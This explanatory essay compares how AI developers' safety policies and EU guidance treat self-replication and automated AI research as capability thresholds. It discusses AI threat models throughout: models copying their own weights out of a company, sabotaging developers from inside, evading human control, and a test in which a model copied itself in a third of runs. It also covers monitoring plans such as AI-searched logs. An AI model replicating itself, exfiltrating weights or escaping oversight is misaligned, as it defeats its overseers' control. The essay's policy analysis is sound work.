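Leading AI companies publish safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to respond, for instance by protecting the model's weights better or limiting what users can do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research. All three also used to treat self-replication as a trigger for action, but each has since downgraded or dropped it. None has a threshold for general intelligence itself.

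### How Anthropic dropped replication

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, autonomous replication and adaptation would trigger stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The test for this capability was broader than its name suggests because, according to Anthropic, it used placeholder tasks to represent work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not trigger them automatically, as the threshold had. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that these abilities, at the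 levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3.

The same revision added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic reasoned that AI systems able to advance AI development could cause rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaced the company's ability to assess the risks. It also reasoned that such systems might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

| Version | Replication | AI research |
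|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Triggers stronger safeguards | No separate threshold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Checkpoint that leads to more testing | One threshold |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Checkpoint | Two thresholds, for automating entry-level research and for dramatic acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | None | One threshold, which either full automation or dramatic acceleration can meet |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current on 2 December 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The changelog has no date for the removal of the replication checkpoint. The entries for the smaller revisions before and after February 2026 list their changes, and the removal isn't among them, so it almost certainly happened in version 3.0, which Anthropic calls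 a comprehensive rewrite.

The changelog gives no specific reason for removing the checkpoint. Anthropic defends its new approach in more general terms, arguing that one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. Neither point explains why replication should matter less than automated research.

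The threshold for misaligned AI covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Its definition doesn't mention copying, though it might still apply to an agent that copied its own weights out of the company.

### What counts as automated research

A company can meet Anthropic's current research threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

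- the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

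Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold (3 × 3). At twice the rate, each would grow 9-fold in a year, for a combined gain of 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic stresses that this differs from making researchers twice as productive, since twice the research effort may not bring twice the progress.

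AI could also do much of the research without meeting this threshold. Suppose good ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI doubles it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case wouldn't count, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the acceleration from AI.

The company writes that it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" but has found this hard to turn into a workable rule. Its current rule measures how fast its models improve overall, so the "self" is the whole laboratory, including its staff. The measurement includes general ability, but a high level of it meets the second condition only if it is also rising unusually fast.

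### The November 2026 declaration

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November ahead of a planned public share sale, Anthropic declares that it has met this threshold. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The previous version had said only that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold.

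A day before the declaration, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the declaration is about where the company's research is heading, while the documentation is about a single model.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and thinks the mid-July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

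However, expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed some material from METR's public assessment, including forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' values. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. For example, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

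The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. This requirement may not apply yet if only future models are expected to cross the threshold. Anthropic told investors it was still working out the implications of its declaration.

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposes five principles for legislation. One is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". None is specifically about self-replication, though the proposed risk assessments and tests could cover it.

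Full recursive self-improvement is more demanding than the research threshold Anthropic says it has met, which allows people to keep doing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, grouped these dangers in one category called "model autonomy". A model could reach the highest level by surviving and replicating in the outside world, copying itself out of the company, or doing AI research on its own.

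The April 2025 version split this category. AI self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories, with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a sustained fivefold speed-up in producing new generations of models. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "research" category, for possible dangers that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI continues to study these but sets no thresholds for them.

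Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company removed it in February 2025. The September 2025 version has two thresholds for AI research, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for fully automating the work of a research team. It also has a separate approach to models that might use reasoning to evade human control, which could catch some agents that try to copy themselves.

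### The EU code and the International AI Safety Report

The EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of large-scale risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It says developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks, including loss of control. It lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes of loss of control, alongside deception and power-seeking.

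The code also lists capabilities that developers should consider when looking for other risks. Self-replication and self-improvement share an entry, while learning new tasks adaptively and automating AI research each have their own, although a model may improve itself by doing AI research. The code leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment and doesn't set thresholds either. It lists autonomous replication and adaptation as relevant to loss of control, and cites the use of AI to speed up AI research as a reason progress might accelerate sharply before 2030.

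| Document | Self-replication | Self-improvement and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No threshold | One threshold |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Under study, no threshold | Two thresholds |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No threshold | Two thresholds |
| EU code (July 2025) | Possible cause of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Capability relevant to loss of control | Possible cause of faster progress |

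### One threshold or several?

The main argument for separate thresholds is that a narrow danger can appear before broader ones. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of its runs in an easy test, but it is nowhere near able to replace a leading company's research staff. A company that watched only for automated research would have no reason to react to such a model. The argument relies on existential separability, which requires at least one model that can replicate but can't automate research.

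The two dangers also call for different precautions. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that its concerns about automated research were generally about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, not about stolen weights. Logging everything that happens in a laboratory would help against such sabotage, but not against a worm that somebody else built from a downloadable model. Preventing that falls more to the people who release weights and secure devices.

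One practical argument for a single measure of general or research ability is that teams with fewer thresholds to test could spend more time on each. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It also found that testing every three months had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

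Replication tests may also become redundant, because a model that could do all the work of an AI company's engineers could surely install a copy of itself. This reasoning depends on replication ability rising along with research ability, or on research ability including the skills needed for replication.

Even if the abilities rise together perfectly, a single threshold can be too high for one of them. Suppose models can copy themselves once they score 40 on some general scale, and can automate AI research once they score 80. Any model that can automate research can then also copy itself, but a company that waits for a score of 80 will do nothing about replication by models that score between 40 and 80. The existing evidence suggests that replication does come first, since models could copy themselves in simple tests well before AI could run a laboratory.

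Supporters of a single research threshold therefore also have to argue that replication isn't very dangerous until models are much more capable. Anthropic gave this kind of explanation in 2024. The claim would be true if copies needed a lot of general ability to keep finding computers and avoid being shut down, but nobody has tested that over months in the real world. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds below its current research threshold, with less demanding precautions.

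A compromise is to use a general measure to decide which models to test, and specific tests to decide what to do about them. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly required a full assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had accumulated.

How well this works depends on the correlation between general ability and the ability to replicate. Suppose developers test for replication only if a model is in the top half for general ability. If both abilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7, about what Pan and colleagues found, a quarter of the models in the top half for replication would go untested. With a correlation of 0.9, one in seven would. Developers could miss fewer by testing more models, but they would lose some of the simplicity.

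The EU's law has a similar weakness. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although regulators can also designate models below that threshold. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B could therefore be good at copying itself and still fall below the threshold.
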